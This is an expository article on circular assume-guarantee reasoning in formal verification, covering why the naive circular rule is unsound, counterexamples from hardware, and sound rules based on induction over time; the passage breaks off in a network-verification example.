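# Circular assume-guarantee reasoning: when components may rely on each other

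## Components, assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a system built from several parts behaves correctly. An engineer proves that each part works correctly if the others do, then combines the proofs into a claim about the whole system. The method belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish facts about programs and circuits. The reasoning is circular when the proof for one part relies on a second part and the proof for the second relies on the first. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have studied when such proofs support a conclusion about the whole system, and the answer depends on the exact meaning of a few terms.

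### States, behaviours and composition

A *state* assigns a value to every variable of the system. A *behaviour* is an infinite sequence of states, one possible history of the whole system. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives both definitions and illustrates them with a program for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The program has two variables, a and b, and keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger. If they start at 18 and 12, the program passes through the states (18, 12), (6, 12) and (6, 6). Even a program that finishes its work has an infinite behaviour, because its last state, here (6, 6), repeats for ever.

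A *component* is a part of the system that controls some variables, its outputs, and reads others, its inputs. It may also have internal variables that no other component can access. The divisor program splits into two components. Component A has output *a* and input *b*, and subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger. Component B does the same with *a* and *b* swapped.

Taken alone, A places no limit on b. The behaviours that A allows therefore include ones in which b jumps from 12 to 5 to 900, as long as a changes only in the way A's code prescribes. B likewise allows arbitrary changes to a. *Composition*, the joining of components into one system, keeps only the behaviours that every component allows, so the behaviours of X1 || X2 are the intersection of the behaviours of X1 and the behaviours of X2. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010)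 proves this for a model in which a component consists of a starting condition, a condition on its steps and a fairness condition (a requirement about what must happen infinitely often). The proof must exclude the case in which two components share a variable x and one requires x to be 1 in the next state while the other requires it to be 0, because the composition then has no next state.

A *property* is also a set of behaviours, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's behaviours belong to the set. Each behaviour can therefore be judged by itself, which limits what a property can express. As *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) points out, a property can require the average response time within any one long execution to stay below a millisecond, but it cannot constrain an average taken across all possible executions.

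### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) named the two basic kinds of property. A *safety property* rules out some bad event. For example, "x is never 1" is a safety property because any failure happens at a definite step, and the record of the system up to that step is enough to show the failure. Formally, a property is a safety property if it contains every behaviour whose finite beginnings can each be continued into a behaviour that satisfies the property.

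A *liveness property* requires some good event to happen eventually, such as x becoming 1. No finite record can refute it, because even after a million steps with x at 0, x may become 1 at the next step. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines it as a property for which every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "x stays at 0 until it becomes 1, and it does become 1" has a safety part (x takes no other value first) and a liveness part (the change happens). Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Safety alone makes a poor specification because a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property, as Abadi and Lamport observed in 1993.

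### What a component needs from its surroundings

The divisor program described above reads b, compares it with a and subtracts it in one indivisible step, but an implementation may need several steps. In Abadi and Lamport's more realistic version, A first copies b into an internal variable, then compares a with the copy, then subtracts the copy. Suppose a is 18 and b is 12. A copies the 12, but b drops to 4 before A subtracts. A then subtracts 12 from 18 and gets 6, whereas the original component would have subtracted 4 and got 14. The copying version correctly implements the original only if b never changes while a is larger than b.

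That condition on b is an *assumption*, something a component needs from its environment. The environment is everything outside the component, including the other components. A *guarantee* is what the component provides in return. The statement "X guarantees P assuming Q" means that every behaviour of X that satisfies Q also satisfies P. The usual notation is ⟨Q⟩ X ⟨P⟩, which in set terms means X ∩ Q ⊆ P. The statement places no requirement on behaviours that violate Q.

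An assumption does not constrain the environment. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a keyboard's designer may assume that the user never presses two keys at once, and the keyboard then guarantees nothing if the user does. The designer cannot *require* single key presses, since the keyboard does not control what the user presses.

Assumptions are hard to avoid, because no component works correctly in every environment. A logic circuit built for inputs of 0 and 1 will not produce a proper output if the voltage on one of its input lines is halfway between the two. Abadi and Lamport also mention hardware queues, which can enter unstable electrical states and behave unpredictably if their inputs change at the wrong moment. A specification that required correct output in every environment would be difficult or impossible to implement.

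A second reason for working component by component is that it can take less computation. Model checking, the standard automatic method of verification, explores the states that a system can reach and checks the property against them. If a system consists of n components with K states each, the whole can have as many as K^n states. This growth is called *state explosion*. Ten components of 100 states each give up to 10^20 combinations, while the ten taken singly have 1,000 states between them. Grumberg and Long (1994) report in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* that compact encodings of large sets of states had made it possible to verify systems with 10^100 states or more, but that many realistic problems were still too large.

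Proving each component separately avoids building the combined state space, but it requires finding the right assumptions first, which Namjoshi and Trefler concede can be difficult. A useful assumption must be strong enough for the component's proof to succeed and weak enough for the other components to satisfy. It should also be much simpler than a full description of those components, or the separate proofs lose their advantage.

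### The one-way chain rule

The simplest way to combine two assume-guarantee proofs is to put them end to end:

- X1 guarantees h assuming f.
- X2 guarantees g assuming h.
- Therefore X1 || X2 guarantees g assuming f.

For example, a driver circuit might keep its output line at a clean 0 or 1 as long as the power supply is steady, and a second circuit might produce clean output as long as its input line is clean. Here f is the condition that the supply is steady, h that the line between the two circuits is clean, and g that the second circuit's output is clean.

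The rule is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Any behaviour of the composition is a behaviour of both X1 and X2. If it satisfies f, then it satisfies h by the first premise, and therefore g by the second.

This argument does not involve time or steps, so the chain rule works for both liveness and safety properties. It also extends to any number of components in a row, with each one's guarantee serving as the next one's assumption. Namjoshi and Trefler compare it to the standard rule for sequential programs, in which the second instruction may start from whatever the first establishes. The components form a pipeline in the proof, even if they run in parallel.

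### Reliance in both directions

Many systems do not look like pipelines to their designers. In the divisor program, the copying versions of A and B depend on each other. A relies on b staying unchanged while a is larger, and B relies on a staying unchanged while b is larger.

Communication protocols have the same shape. In the two-phase handshake, a common way of passing values between two pieces of hardware, the channel carries a value (val) and two bits. The sender controls the value and the bit sig, and the receiver controls the bit ack. Equal bits mean that the channel is free. To send, the sender writes a value and flips sig; to acknowledge receipt, the receiver flips ack. Abadi and Lamport trace the sending of 37, 4 and 19:

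| | start | 37 sent | 37 acknowledged | 4 sent | 4 acknowledged | 19 sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sig | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| val | – | 37 | 37 | 4 | 4 | 19 |

The receiver relies on the sender not to change the value while the bits differ, because otherwise the receiver might read the value while it is changing. The sender relies on the receiver to flip ack only after taking the value, because otherwise the sender would overwrite a value that had not been read. To prove each component correct, a designer naturally assumes that the other behaves correctly.

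*Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives a larger example, the Time-Triggered Architecture, which is a design for fault-tolerant real-time computer networks. Its clock synchronisation service keeps the computers' clocks in step, and its group membership service tracks which computers are currently taking part. Each service depends on the other. Rushby regards this circular dependency as a real phenomenon, even though one might hope to restate the system as a one-way chain, and thinks engineers need a proof rule that accommodates it.

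Rules of this kind appeared in the early 1980s. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, treated components that communicate only by messages, and specified each with an assumption r and a guarantee s. Stark (1986), in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, explains that s must hold before any message has passed, and that afterwards, if r holds for every strictly shorter prefix of a message record, s must hold for the record itself. The guarantee must therefore hold for one message longer than the assumption, and the later induction arguments depend on this. To combine components, Misra and Chandy allow all the assumptions to be derived from all the guarantees together with whatever the environment provides.

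Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, deals with programs that share memory. His rely-conditions and guarantee-conditions describe pairs of earlier and later states, and so limit how the shared variables may change. In one example, several tasks search different portions of an array at once for the first entry that passes some test, and a shared variable t holds the lowest successful position found so far. Each task relies on the others never to raise t, since raising it could lose a successful position already found. Each task also guarantees to change t only by lowering it to a position that passes. Jones requires each task's guarantee to be at least as strong as the condition the others rely on, and he wants this settled before anyone writes the tasks. Earlier methods checked for interference between finished programs, when a failure could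 expose a mistaken assumption that much of the work already depended on. Jones acknowledged that his method did not yet handle deadlock, in which components wait for one another forever.

Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1984) brought temporal logic, a notation for properties of behaviours with operators such as "always" and "eventually", into assume-guarantee reasoning. Later work adopted Pnueli's reading of ⟨Q⟩ X ⟨P⟩. As Grumberg and Long explain it, whenever X is part of a system that satisfies Q, that system must also satisfy P. According to Abadi and Lamport, Pnueli's proof rule was more general than Misra and Chandy's and could handle liveness, but it required the user to supply an explicit induction step.

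If one leaves out the induction step and the careful timing of Misra and Chandy's assertions, what remains is the bare idea of mutual reliance. Rushby writes it as a rule with two premises, here called the *naive circular rule*:

- ⟨P2⟩ X1 ⟨P1⟩: X1 guarantees P1 assuming P2.
- ⟨P1⟩ X2 ⟨P2⟩: X2 guarantees P2 assuming P1.
- Therefore ⟨true⟩ X1 || X2 ⟨P1 and P2⟩: together, X1 and X2 guarantee both properties.

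Every behaviour satisfies the assumption "true" in the last line, so the conclusion is unconditional, although both premises are conditional. In the handshake, P1 would be the property that the sender follows the protocol, and P2 the property that the receiver does. An engineer who had proved each property by assuming the other would conclude that the connected components follow the protocol in every behaviour they can produce.

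## How two valid proofs can support a false conclusion

The naive circular rule is unsound. Every behaviour of X1 || X2 is a behaviour of X1, so by the first premise it satisfies P1 if it satisfies P2. It is also a behaviour of X2, so by the second premise it satisfies P2 if it satisfies P1. So in each behaviour, the two properties either both hold or both fail. The rule's conclusion is that both hold in every behaviour, but the premises do not rule out behaviours in which both fail.

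In purely logical terms, the rule derives "P1 and P2" from "P1 implies P2" and "P2 implies P1". In a 1993 paper, Abadi and Lamport called this an "apparently absurd deduction" and proved it valid for safety properties under some further conditions. A counterexample is any composition that satisfies the premises but has a behaviour in which both guarantees fail.

### Two processes that copy each other

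The simplest example comes from Abadi and Lamport's 1995 paper. Process Xc controls the variable c and repeatedly executes c := d, which copies the current value of d into c. Process Xd controls d and repeatedly executes d := c. Both variables start at 0. The table below assumes that each process copies once per step, so it sets its own variable to the value the other variable had one step earlier. The upper two rows show the processes running together. The lower two rows show Xc in a different environment, which sets d to 1 at step 2.

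| | step 0 | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 | step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, with Xc and Xd together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d, with Xc and Xd together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d, set by another environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c, with Xc in that environment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Take the properties "c is always 0" and "d is always 0". Xc starts with c at 0 and writes only values of d into it, so c stays at 0 if d does. The same argument works for Xd with the variables swapped. Both premises are true, and so is the conclusion, since neither variable changes when the processes run together.

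The argument fails for the properties "c eventually equals 1" and "d eventually equals 1". Both premises are again true, because if d ever equals 1, then c equals 1 one step later, as the lower rows show, and the same holds with c and d swapped. But the conclusion is false, because the two processes together leave both variables at 0 forever.

The code and the starting values are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the properties. If "c is always 0" is violated, the violation happens at a definite step. Because copying takes a step, c can become nonzero only if d became nonzero earlier, and d only if c did so earlier still. Both variables start at 0, so this is impossible. Induction over time makes this a general proof.

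No similar argument works for the liveness property "c eventually equals 1". Both guarantees fail only over the whole infinite behaviour, so there is no step at which either process fails first. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

Their 1993 paper makes the same comparison with two systems that exchange messages. One waits to receive a 2 and then sends a 1, and the other waits to receive a 1 and then sends a 2. Suppose each guarantees never to send its number, assuming that it never receives the other's. The circular conclusion that neither number is ever sent is then true. If "never" becomes "eventually" throughout, each system still meets its specification, but the connected pair sends nothing, so the conclusion is false. Rushby gives a version with shared variables, in which X1 waits until y = 1 and then sets x to 1, while X2 waits until x = 1 and then sets y to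 1. If x and y both start at 0, both processes can wait forever.

### A deadlock that separate proofs miss

Hardware engineers do use the naive rule. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, attributes this to the usual language for hardware properties, which lets an engineer mark any property as something to prove or to assume. The engineer proves each property on the block of circuitry responsible for it and assumes it when checking the neighbouring block. McMillan's sound rule also needs an ordering of the properties, which can become a burden to maintain when there are many.

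They describe a deadlock in a simplified version of a real design, based on the AXI4 standard for connecting blocks on a chip. A *master* issues reads and writes, and a *slave* answers them. The master guarantees that it will eventually accept any write response the slave offers. The slave guarantees that once the master has accepted the first half of a two-part read response, the second half will eventually follow. To save space, each block keeps both kinds of response in a single two-entry queue and handles them in order.

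The slave sends the first half of a read response and then a write response, which fills the master's queue. The master cannot clear the read response until its second half arrives, but that half is behind another write response in the slave's queue. The master cannot accept that write response until the read is complete, so the two components are deadlocked.

Both guarantees failed when the engineers checked the master and slave as one system, but both proofs passed when they checked each block separately and assumed the other's guarantee. In the slave's proof, the second half of the read fails to arrive only in behaviours where the master never accepts the write response. The assumption about the master excludes exactly those behaviours from the check.

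Agarwal and colleagues then replaced "eventually" with deadlines, which turned both guarantees into safety properties. They gave the master 8 clock cycles to accept a write response and varied the slave's deadline. The master's proof passed only when the slave had at most 9 cycles, and the slave's proof passed only when it had at least 12. With 10 or 11 cycles, both proofs failed. Other deadlines for the master gave similar results. No choice of deadlines let both proofs pass despite the deadlock, which supports the diagnosis that the problem arose because a violation of "eventually" happens at no particular cycle. With deadlines, each failure happens at a particular cycle, so a block cannot meet its own deadline just by assuming that its neighbour will meet a later one.

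### Reliance within the same step

The naive rule can fail even when all the properties are safety properties. Suppose that Xc, instead of copying d, keeps c equal to d in every state, and that Xd keeps d equal to c in every state. In a circuit, this would mean two pieces of logic connected in a loop, with no clocked memory between them to delay the signal.

"c is always 0" and "d is always 0" are safety properties. Both premises still hold, because c equals d, so if either is always 0, the other is too. But the composition now permits every behaviour in which c and d are equal, including the one in which both are always 1.

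Requiring both variables to start at 0 does not help, because they can change together later:

| | step 0 | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The copying processes could never produce this behaviour, since c can be 1 at step 2 only if d was 1 at step 1, but the same-instant rule allows it. Unlike the omissions above, this failure happens at a definite step. However, both guarantees fail at that same step, so the argument lacks the delay it needs between one component's failure and the other's.

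Agarwal and colleagues report that commercial tools warn about loops in the circuitry itself. They do not warn when part of the loop runs through the properties. In one such case, block A drives a signal f, and block B sets a signal g equal to f within the same clock cycle. There are three properties:

- p1, which A must guarantee: f is 1.
- p2, which B must guarantee: g is 1.
- p3, which B must also guarantee: if f is 0, then g is 0.

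To check A, the engineer assumes p2 and p3. If f were 0, p3 would require g to be 0, which contradicts p2. So f must be 1, and the proof succeeds whatever circuitry A contains. To check B, the engineer assumes that f is 1. B copies f, so g is 1, and p3 holds because its condition never arises. If the signals are correct at reset, all the proofs pass, even if A is faulty and drops f to 0 ten cycles later.

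### A property that supports itself

In the example with f and g, the assumptions used for A already imply the property to be proved about A. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* gives the simplest case of this, in which two components allow every behaviour and one property P serves as both guarantees and both assumptions. P can be any property that some behaviour violates, such as "x is never 1".

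Each premise now amounts to "if x is never 1, then x is never 1" (in set terms, X ∩ P ⊆ P), which is true of any component. The conclusion that x is never 1 in any behaviour of the composition is false, because the components allow x to take any value at any time.

The same problem arises with less permissive components. Let X be any component and P any property that X sometimes violates, and compose X with a copy of itself. Composition is intersection in this model, so X || X has the same behaviours as X. Both premises are still X ∩ P ⊆ P, which is always true, so the naive rule "proves" that X satisfies P. Without restrictions, the rule would prove every property of every component.

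This argument does not depend on any facts about programs, states or time. In *A Lattice-Theoretic Framework For Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Maier (2003) notes that counterexamples exist in every non-trivial *meet-semilattice*, an ordered collection in which any two elements have a greatest lower bound. For two sets of behaviours, this bound is their intersection. Changing the notation for systems and properties therefore will not make the rule sound. Maier concludes that the rule needs a side condition, an extra requirement that excludes the unsound cases. The side condition must also leave the rule usable, since a condition that is never satisfied would make the rule sound but impossible to apply.

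The circular argument in the abstract example fails partly because neither component is responsible for P. In *A Logical View of Composition*, Abadi and Plotkin make responsibility an explicit condition and point out that the circular principle fails for safety properties if the two guarantees are the same. Their sound example has two processes, and only the first writes x1 and only the second writes x2. The first guarantees that x1 never decreases, assuming that x2 never does, and the second guarantees that x2 never decreases, assuming that x1 never does. In their model, a single process makes each change of state, so a step that lowers x1 cannot also lower x2. But when both guarantees are the same P, any step that breaks one breaks the other. Maier's example with "x is never 1" can therefore be seen as the same-instant loop, with a single property in place of two equal variables.

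### Premises that hold because both sides have failed

Abadi and Lamport take the problem to its extreme with the divisor program. They want to show that the copying versions of the two components, run together, implement the original program. Their first attempt at a rule has three premises:

- The copying version of A implements the original A under its assumption about b.
- The copying version of B implements the original B under its assumption about a.
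- The original A and B together satisfy both assumptions.

For the actual program, all three premises and the conclusion are true. To test the rule, Abadi and Lamport replace both assumptions and both original components with the formula "false", which no behaviour satisfies. Each premise then becomes the claim that any behaviour satisfying "false" satisfies "false", which is true because there are no behaviours to check. The conclusion would be that the copying versions, run together, have no behaviours, which is wrong for any program that can run.

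"False" is technically a safety property, since the first state of any behaviour violates it, so the example does not depend on omissions. It depends on the meaning of "X guarantees P assuming Q", which requires nothing of X in a behaviour that violates Q. Here both sides fail in the first state, so both premises are *vacuously* true, meaning true only because their conditions are never met.

Less extreme specifications have the same weakness, because the truth of the statement also doesn't depend on when Q fails. Abadi and Lamport came to see this as a defect of the form they had used in 1993, "E implies M", where E is the assumption and M the guarantee. That form allows a component to break its guarantee before the environment breaks the assumption. A keyboard could type the wrong letter on Monday and still meet its specification if the user pressed two keys at once on Tuesday. Their later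 form, E +▷ M, requires the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

The same order of events can hide a real fault. In another example from Agarwal and colleagues, block A sends packets to block B, which stores them in a queue that holds up to eight. A four-bit counter, with values from 0 to 15, tracks the number of stored packets. A guarantees that the counter plus any packet it is sending never exceeds 8. B guarantees that it never removes a packet when the counter is 0.

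Suppose B has a bug and removes a packet from the empty queue while A is sending nothing. This breaks B's guarantee and makes the four-bit counter wrap from 0 to 15. In the next cycle the counter exceeds 8, so A's guarantee fails too, even though A behaved correctly.

An engineer who checks B assumes A's guarantee. Every history that contains the bug then reaches a dead end one cycle later, because continuing would violate the assumption. Some commercial tools discard dead ends, by default or as an option, and therefore report that B is correct. This result is right under the definition of ⟨Q⟩ X ⟨P⟩, since no infinite behaviour of B both contains the bug and satisfies the assumption. Agarwal and colleagues recommend restating A's guarantee as "when the counter is at 8, A does not send". A counter at 15 does not violate this version, so the faulty history can continue and the check on B fails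 as it should.

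## Why induction over time breaks the circle

The copying processes keep c and d at 0 because neither variable can become nonzero before the other. The same argument works for any two components whose guarantees are safety properties, provided each relies only on what the other did at earlier steps.

### The first violation

Say that a safety property P *holds at step n* if the record of the system from step 0 to step n does not violate it. The premises of the naive rule, with a delay added, are then:

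- In every behaviour of X1 and at every step n, P1 holds at step n if P2 holds at all steps before n.
- In every behaviour of X2 and at every step n, P2 holds at step n if P1 holds at all steps before n.

The conclusion is that both guarantees hold at every step of every behaviour of X1 || X2.

To prove it, suppose that some behaviour of X1 || X2 violates P1 or P2. Both are safety properties, so the violation happens at a definite step. Let n be the earliest step at which either guarantee fails, and suppose that P1 fails there. Then P2 holds at every step before n. The behaviour is also a behaviour of X1, so by the first premise P1 holds at step n, which contradicts the supposition that it fails there. If P2 fails at step n, the same argument works with X2 and the second premise.

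The dependencies no longer form a circle once they include step numbers. P1 at step 5 depends on P2 at steps 0 to 4, P2 at step 4 depends on P1 at steps 0 to 3, and so on back to step 0, which depends on no earlier step.

Rushby checked this kind of argument for McMillan's rule with the PVS theorem prover. The final proof is a short induction on the step number, in which the induction hypothesis covers all earlier steps. Rushby's first attempt was long and difficult, and other groups had apparently spent months on similar projects without success.

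### What the proof needs

The proof depends on four conditions:

- **A violation has a first step.** Otherwise there is no earliest n to choose.
- **Each component relies only on earlier steps.** At step n, the argument has established only that the other guarantee held before n.
- **Each guarantee holds at step 0 with nothing assumed.** No step comes before step 0, so the premise requires the guarantee to hold there unconditionally.
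- **The composed system can always take a next step.** The premises cover infinite behaviours, so they apply to a run that has reached step n only if that run can continue.

Liveness properties do not meet the first condition, and safety properties can also fail to meet it if time is continuous. Suppose time is a nonnegative real number, and Xc guarantees that c = 0 at time t if d was 0 at all times before t. Xd makes the same guarantee with c and d swapped. Now let both variables be 0 at time 0 and 1 at every later time. At any time t after 0, d was already 1 at time t/2, so Xc's guarantee does not constrain c. By the same argument, Xd's guarantee does not constrain d. Both components therefore meet their specifications, even though neither variable stays 0. The induction fails because there is no smallest positive number, and so no earliest failure. It works if each component needs some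 fixed minimum time to react, because it can then proceed in intervals of that length.

Time without a beginning causes a similar failure. If the copying processes had always been running, both variables could always have been 1, with each copy explained by an earlier one.

If components may rely on each other's behavior in the present step, two guarantees can fail together, as they did when c and d had to be equal at every instant.

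The starting condition matters even when every later step is correct. If the copying processes start with both variables at 1, both variables stay at 1 forever. Each process still meets its delayed premise from step 1 onwards, because c at step n copies d at step n − 1 and is therefore 0 if d was 0 at all earlier steps. Only the requirement at step 0 excludes this case. Before turning to McMillan's version, Rushby sketches a rule in which X1 guarantees P1 up to time t + 1 if P2 holds up to time t. If t starts at 0, that rule needs a separate check that both guarantees hold at time 0.

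The last condition rules out systems that get stuck. Without it, a run could break a guarantee and then reach a dead end, as with the queue bug. Such a run is not part of any infinite behaviour, so the premises would not exclude it.

A *non-blocking component* always has a permitted next step, whatever its environment does. Two such components can always take a next step together if they control different variables and neither one's next outputs depend on the other's outputs at the same instant. Each can then choose its own next values without creating a conflict.

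### Putting the delay in the specification or in the component

The ordinary statement ⟨P2⟩ X1 ⟨P1⟩ lets the proof for X1 use P2 at every step, including the current one. An engineer can strengthen the specification so that the proof may use P2 only at earlier steps. Misra and Chandy's rule, Abadi and Lamport's E +▷ M, and McMillan's "q constrains p" all do this. McMillan's version means that p holds at each step if q held at all earlier steps.

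This approach allows any kind of component, but each one has to satisfy the stronger premise. The version of Xc that keeps c equal to d at every instant does not satisfy it, because even if d was 0 at all earlier steps, d may become 1 at the present step, and c then becomes 1 too. The error therefore shows up when the engineer tries to prove the premise for Xc.

The alternative is to restrict the components to *Moore machines*, which are state machines whose outputs depend only on their current state. In Maier's definition, a Moore machine has at least one initial state and, for every state and combination of inputs, at least one next state. Its outputs depend only on the current state, so the inputs at step n can affect them only from step n + 1 onwards. Clocked hardware works this way if every output comes directly from a register. Two Moore machines are compatible if they have no output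 in common. Their composition is then another Moore machine, so it cannot get stuck.

For these machines the naive premises are enough, provided that Moore machines also describe the guarantees and that each guarantee concerns only its own component's outputs. Suppose that P1 fails at step n and that neither guarantee failed earlier. X1's outputs at step n do not depend on its inputs at step n, so we can replace those inputs with values that P2 permits without changing the outputs. Such values exist because the machine that describes P2 always has a next state, and the behaviour can continue from there without violating P2. P1 still fails at step n, but P2 now holds throughout, which contradicts the premise ⟨P2⟩ X1 ⟨P1⟩.

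Many circuits do not fit this restriction because some of their outputs respond to inputs within the same clock cycle. *Mealy machines* allow such responses, as do Alur and Henzinger's *reactive modules*. According to Maier, the circular rules for these models require that the components' combined same-cycle dependencies contain no loop.

For example, suppose c copies the current value of d, and d copies the previous value of c. Within each step, d receives its value first and c second. If c is nonzero at step 5, then d was nonzero at step 5, so c was nonzero at step 4. The first-violation argument still works if we order events by step and then by position within the step. One delay in the loop is therefore enough, and the other links can be immediate.

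### One induction for many kinds of system

By 2003, researchers had been publishing circular rules for more than twenty years, usually with a separate induction for each kind of system. Maier set out to do the induction once, in a setting abstract enough to cover many kinds. The framework treats both systems and properties as elements of a lattice, an ordered structure in which elements can be combined. It requires that every element can be built from a set of basic pieces, with no endless descent from larger pieces to smaller ones. In the simplest case, each piece is a finite history together with its beginnings. A finite history has only finitely many shorter beginnings, and the framework uses this to express the requirement that a violation has a first step.

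Maier's side condition is that the two guarantees, P1 and P2, must not *block each other*. They block each other if some history satisfies neither although every shorter beginning of it satisfies both, so that a single extension breaks both at once. Under this condition, the naive premises are sound.

The proof again starts from a first failure, a shortest history of the composed system that violates either guarantee. All its shorter beginnings satisfy both, so the last step breaks at most one of them. Suppose P2 survives. Then P2 holds for the whole history, including its last step, so by the premise for X1, P1 holds as well. This contradicts the assumption that the history violates a guarantee. The proof can use P2 at the present step here because P1 and P2 cannot fail together.

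The condition is also necessary for the rule to work for every pair of components. Suppose P1 and P2 block each other, and both components allow only the offending history and its beginnings. The full history violates P2, so any of these that satisfies P2 is a shorter beginning and therefore also satisfies P1. The same holds with P1 and P2 swapped, so both premises are true. But the composition allows the full history, which violates both guarantees.

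When Maier applied the framework to Moore machines, even the simplest guarantees appeared to block each other. For example, a step that assigns values to both c and d can turn both from 0 to 1, which breaks the guarantees "c is always 0" and "d is always 0" at once. Maier therefore divided each step into smaller ones that each set a single variable, so that setting c can break only the guarantee about c, and likewise for d. With the outputs separated, the guarantees of compatible Moore machines never block each other.

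The smaller steps also reveal the problem with the faulty version of Xc that keeps c equal to d at every instant. Its histories now include one in which c has become 1 and d has no new value yet. This history violates "c is always 0" but not "d is always 0", so the premise for Xc fails. Engineers who use the resulting rule for Moore machines do not have to work with these partial steps, because Maier proves that every complete history of one machine is also a history of another exactly when the same is true of their partial histories.

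The general condition can be difficult to apply directly because no algorithm can decide it in every case. Practical rules therefore replace it with something easier to check, such as separate outputs. Rules for *Kripke structures* can't rely on separate outputs, because this standard model doesn't distinguish inputs from outputs. Two components can therefore disagree about a shared variable and deadlock. Maier's rule for these structures, from *A Set-Theoretic Framework for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2001), requires the pair to be free of deadlock. Checking this means examining the states that the components can reach, which may offset some of the computation saved by separate proofs.

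The framework requires that composing a system with itself gives the same system. This holds when composition is intersection, but not in some mathematical models of communicating processes, where two copies of a process can do things that one copy cannot. The framework also excludes running one program after another, because the order matters. Work on foundations continues with *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), which builds a framework for safety problems on a generalised form of Moore machine.

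### Why "always" works and "eventually" does not

Fixed points give another explanation of why circular proofs work for safety but not for liveness. A *fixed point* of an operation is something that the operation leaves unchanged. Consider the property "x is always 0". A behaviour satisfies it exactly when x is 0 now and the rest of the behaviour, from the next step onwards, satisfies the same property. The set Z of behaviours that satisfy it is therefore a solution of this equation:

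Z = the behaviours in which x is 0 now and the rest is in Z.

The empty set is also a solution. "x is always 0" is the largest one, called the *greatest fixed point*.

For "x eventually equals 1", the equation is:

Z = the behaviours in which x is 1 now or the rest is in Z.

The set of all behaviours, including those in which x never becomes 1, solves this equation. The intended property is the smallest solution, the *least fixed point*.

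Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation can produce either solution. The process reaches the greatest fixed point by starting from the set of all behaviours and removing some each time, and the least by starting from the empty set and adding some.

| Times applied | Towards "x is always 0" | Towards "x eventually equals 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every behaviour | no behaviour |
| 1 | x is 0 at step 0 | x is 1 at step 0 |
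| 2 | x is 0 at steps 0 and 1 | x is 1 at step 0 or step 1 |
| 3 | x is 0 at steps 0, 1 and 2 | x is 1 at step 0, 1 or 2 |

Each premise of a circular proof takes the argument from one row to the next. For the copying processes, if d is 0 for the first k steps, then c is 0 for the first k + 1. Likewise, if d equals 1 somewhere in the first k steps, then c equals 1 somewhere in the first k + 1. Both statements are true, so the two arguments differ only in their starting row. Every behaviour belongs to the top row of the "always" column, so the base case of that induction needs no proof. The base case of the "eventually" induction fails because no behaviour belongs to the top row of that column.

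A designer could supply a starting point by showing separately that d equals 1 by step 7. But that would prove that d eventually equals 1 without the circular argument.

Maier's framework leads to the same restriction. In its version for assume-guarantee specifications, an infinite behaviour is ordered after all its finite beginnings. Two liveness properties can both hold for every finite beginning and then both fail for the infinite behaviour, so they block each other. The rule therefore requires at least one property in each assumption-guarantee pair to be a safety property. A mixed pair still does not allow useful circular reasoning, because a liveness assumption excludes no finite history and so cannot help a component prove a safety guarantee.

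### Clocks and membership in the Time-Triggered Architecture

The Time-Triggered Architecture is used for systems such as aircraft flight control and electronic "by-wire" controls in cars. In *An Overview of The Time Triggered Architecture (TTA) And its Formal Verification*, Rushby gives the architecture's reliability target as a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for ten hours, with no outage longer than 10 milliseconds. Its computers share a communication line and take turns transmitting on a timetable, so their clocks must agree.

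Clock synchronisation and group membership depend on each other, but as Rushby points out, the dependency always goes back in time. Synchronisation in round t depends on group membership in round t − 1, which depends on synchronisation in round t − 2. Starting from round 4, the dependencies are:

| Round 4 | Round 3 | Round 2 | Round 1 | Round 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synchronisation | membership | synchronisation | membership | synchronisation |
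| membership | synchronisation | membership | synchronisation | membership |

Each row is a chain that ends at round 0. The two chains never meet, so the start-up procedure has to establish both services. If it established only synchronisation, the lower chain would have no starting point, so nothing would support the claim that membership is correct in round 4.

Induction removes the logical circle, but it still requires a proof that each service works in one round if the other worked in the round before. Rushby suggested, as future work, applying McMillan's rule to the two services. His *An Overview of Formal Verification For the Time-Triggered Architecture* (2002) reports that some of the architecture's algorithms had been verified only in simplified form or under restricted assumptions about faults. If a fault outside those assumptions occurs in one round, the premise for that round may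 be false, and the induction then supports no conclusion about later rounds.

### Putting time into network proofs

*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, 2023) presents Timepiece, a tool for checking the configuration of large computer networks. Routers tell their neighbours which destinations they can reach, and each router selects the best route it has heard about. Timepiece is designed to check each router separately, using an *interface* that describes the routes each neighbour might send. Many earlier tools ignored the order of messages and considered only *stable states*, in which no router can find a better route. The paper reports that checking routers separately with interfaces is unsound if only stable states are considered.

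Their example has a router w that announces a route to v. Router v passes it to d, and d passes it to e. Routes can also travel back from d to v. Each route has a preference number, a length that grows by one with each hop, and a tag that shows whether it came from inside the company's network. The link from w to v adds the tag, and the link from d to e drops untagged routes. An outside router, n, is also connected to v, but a filter discards its routes. If all routers update together, the route spreads as follows:

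| | time 0 | time 1 | time 2 | time 3 |
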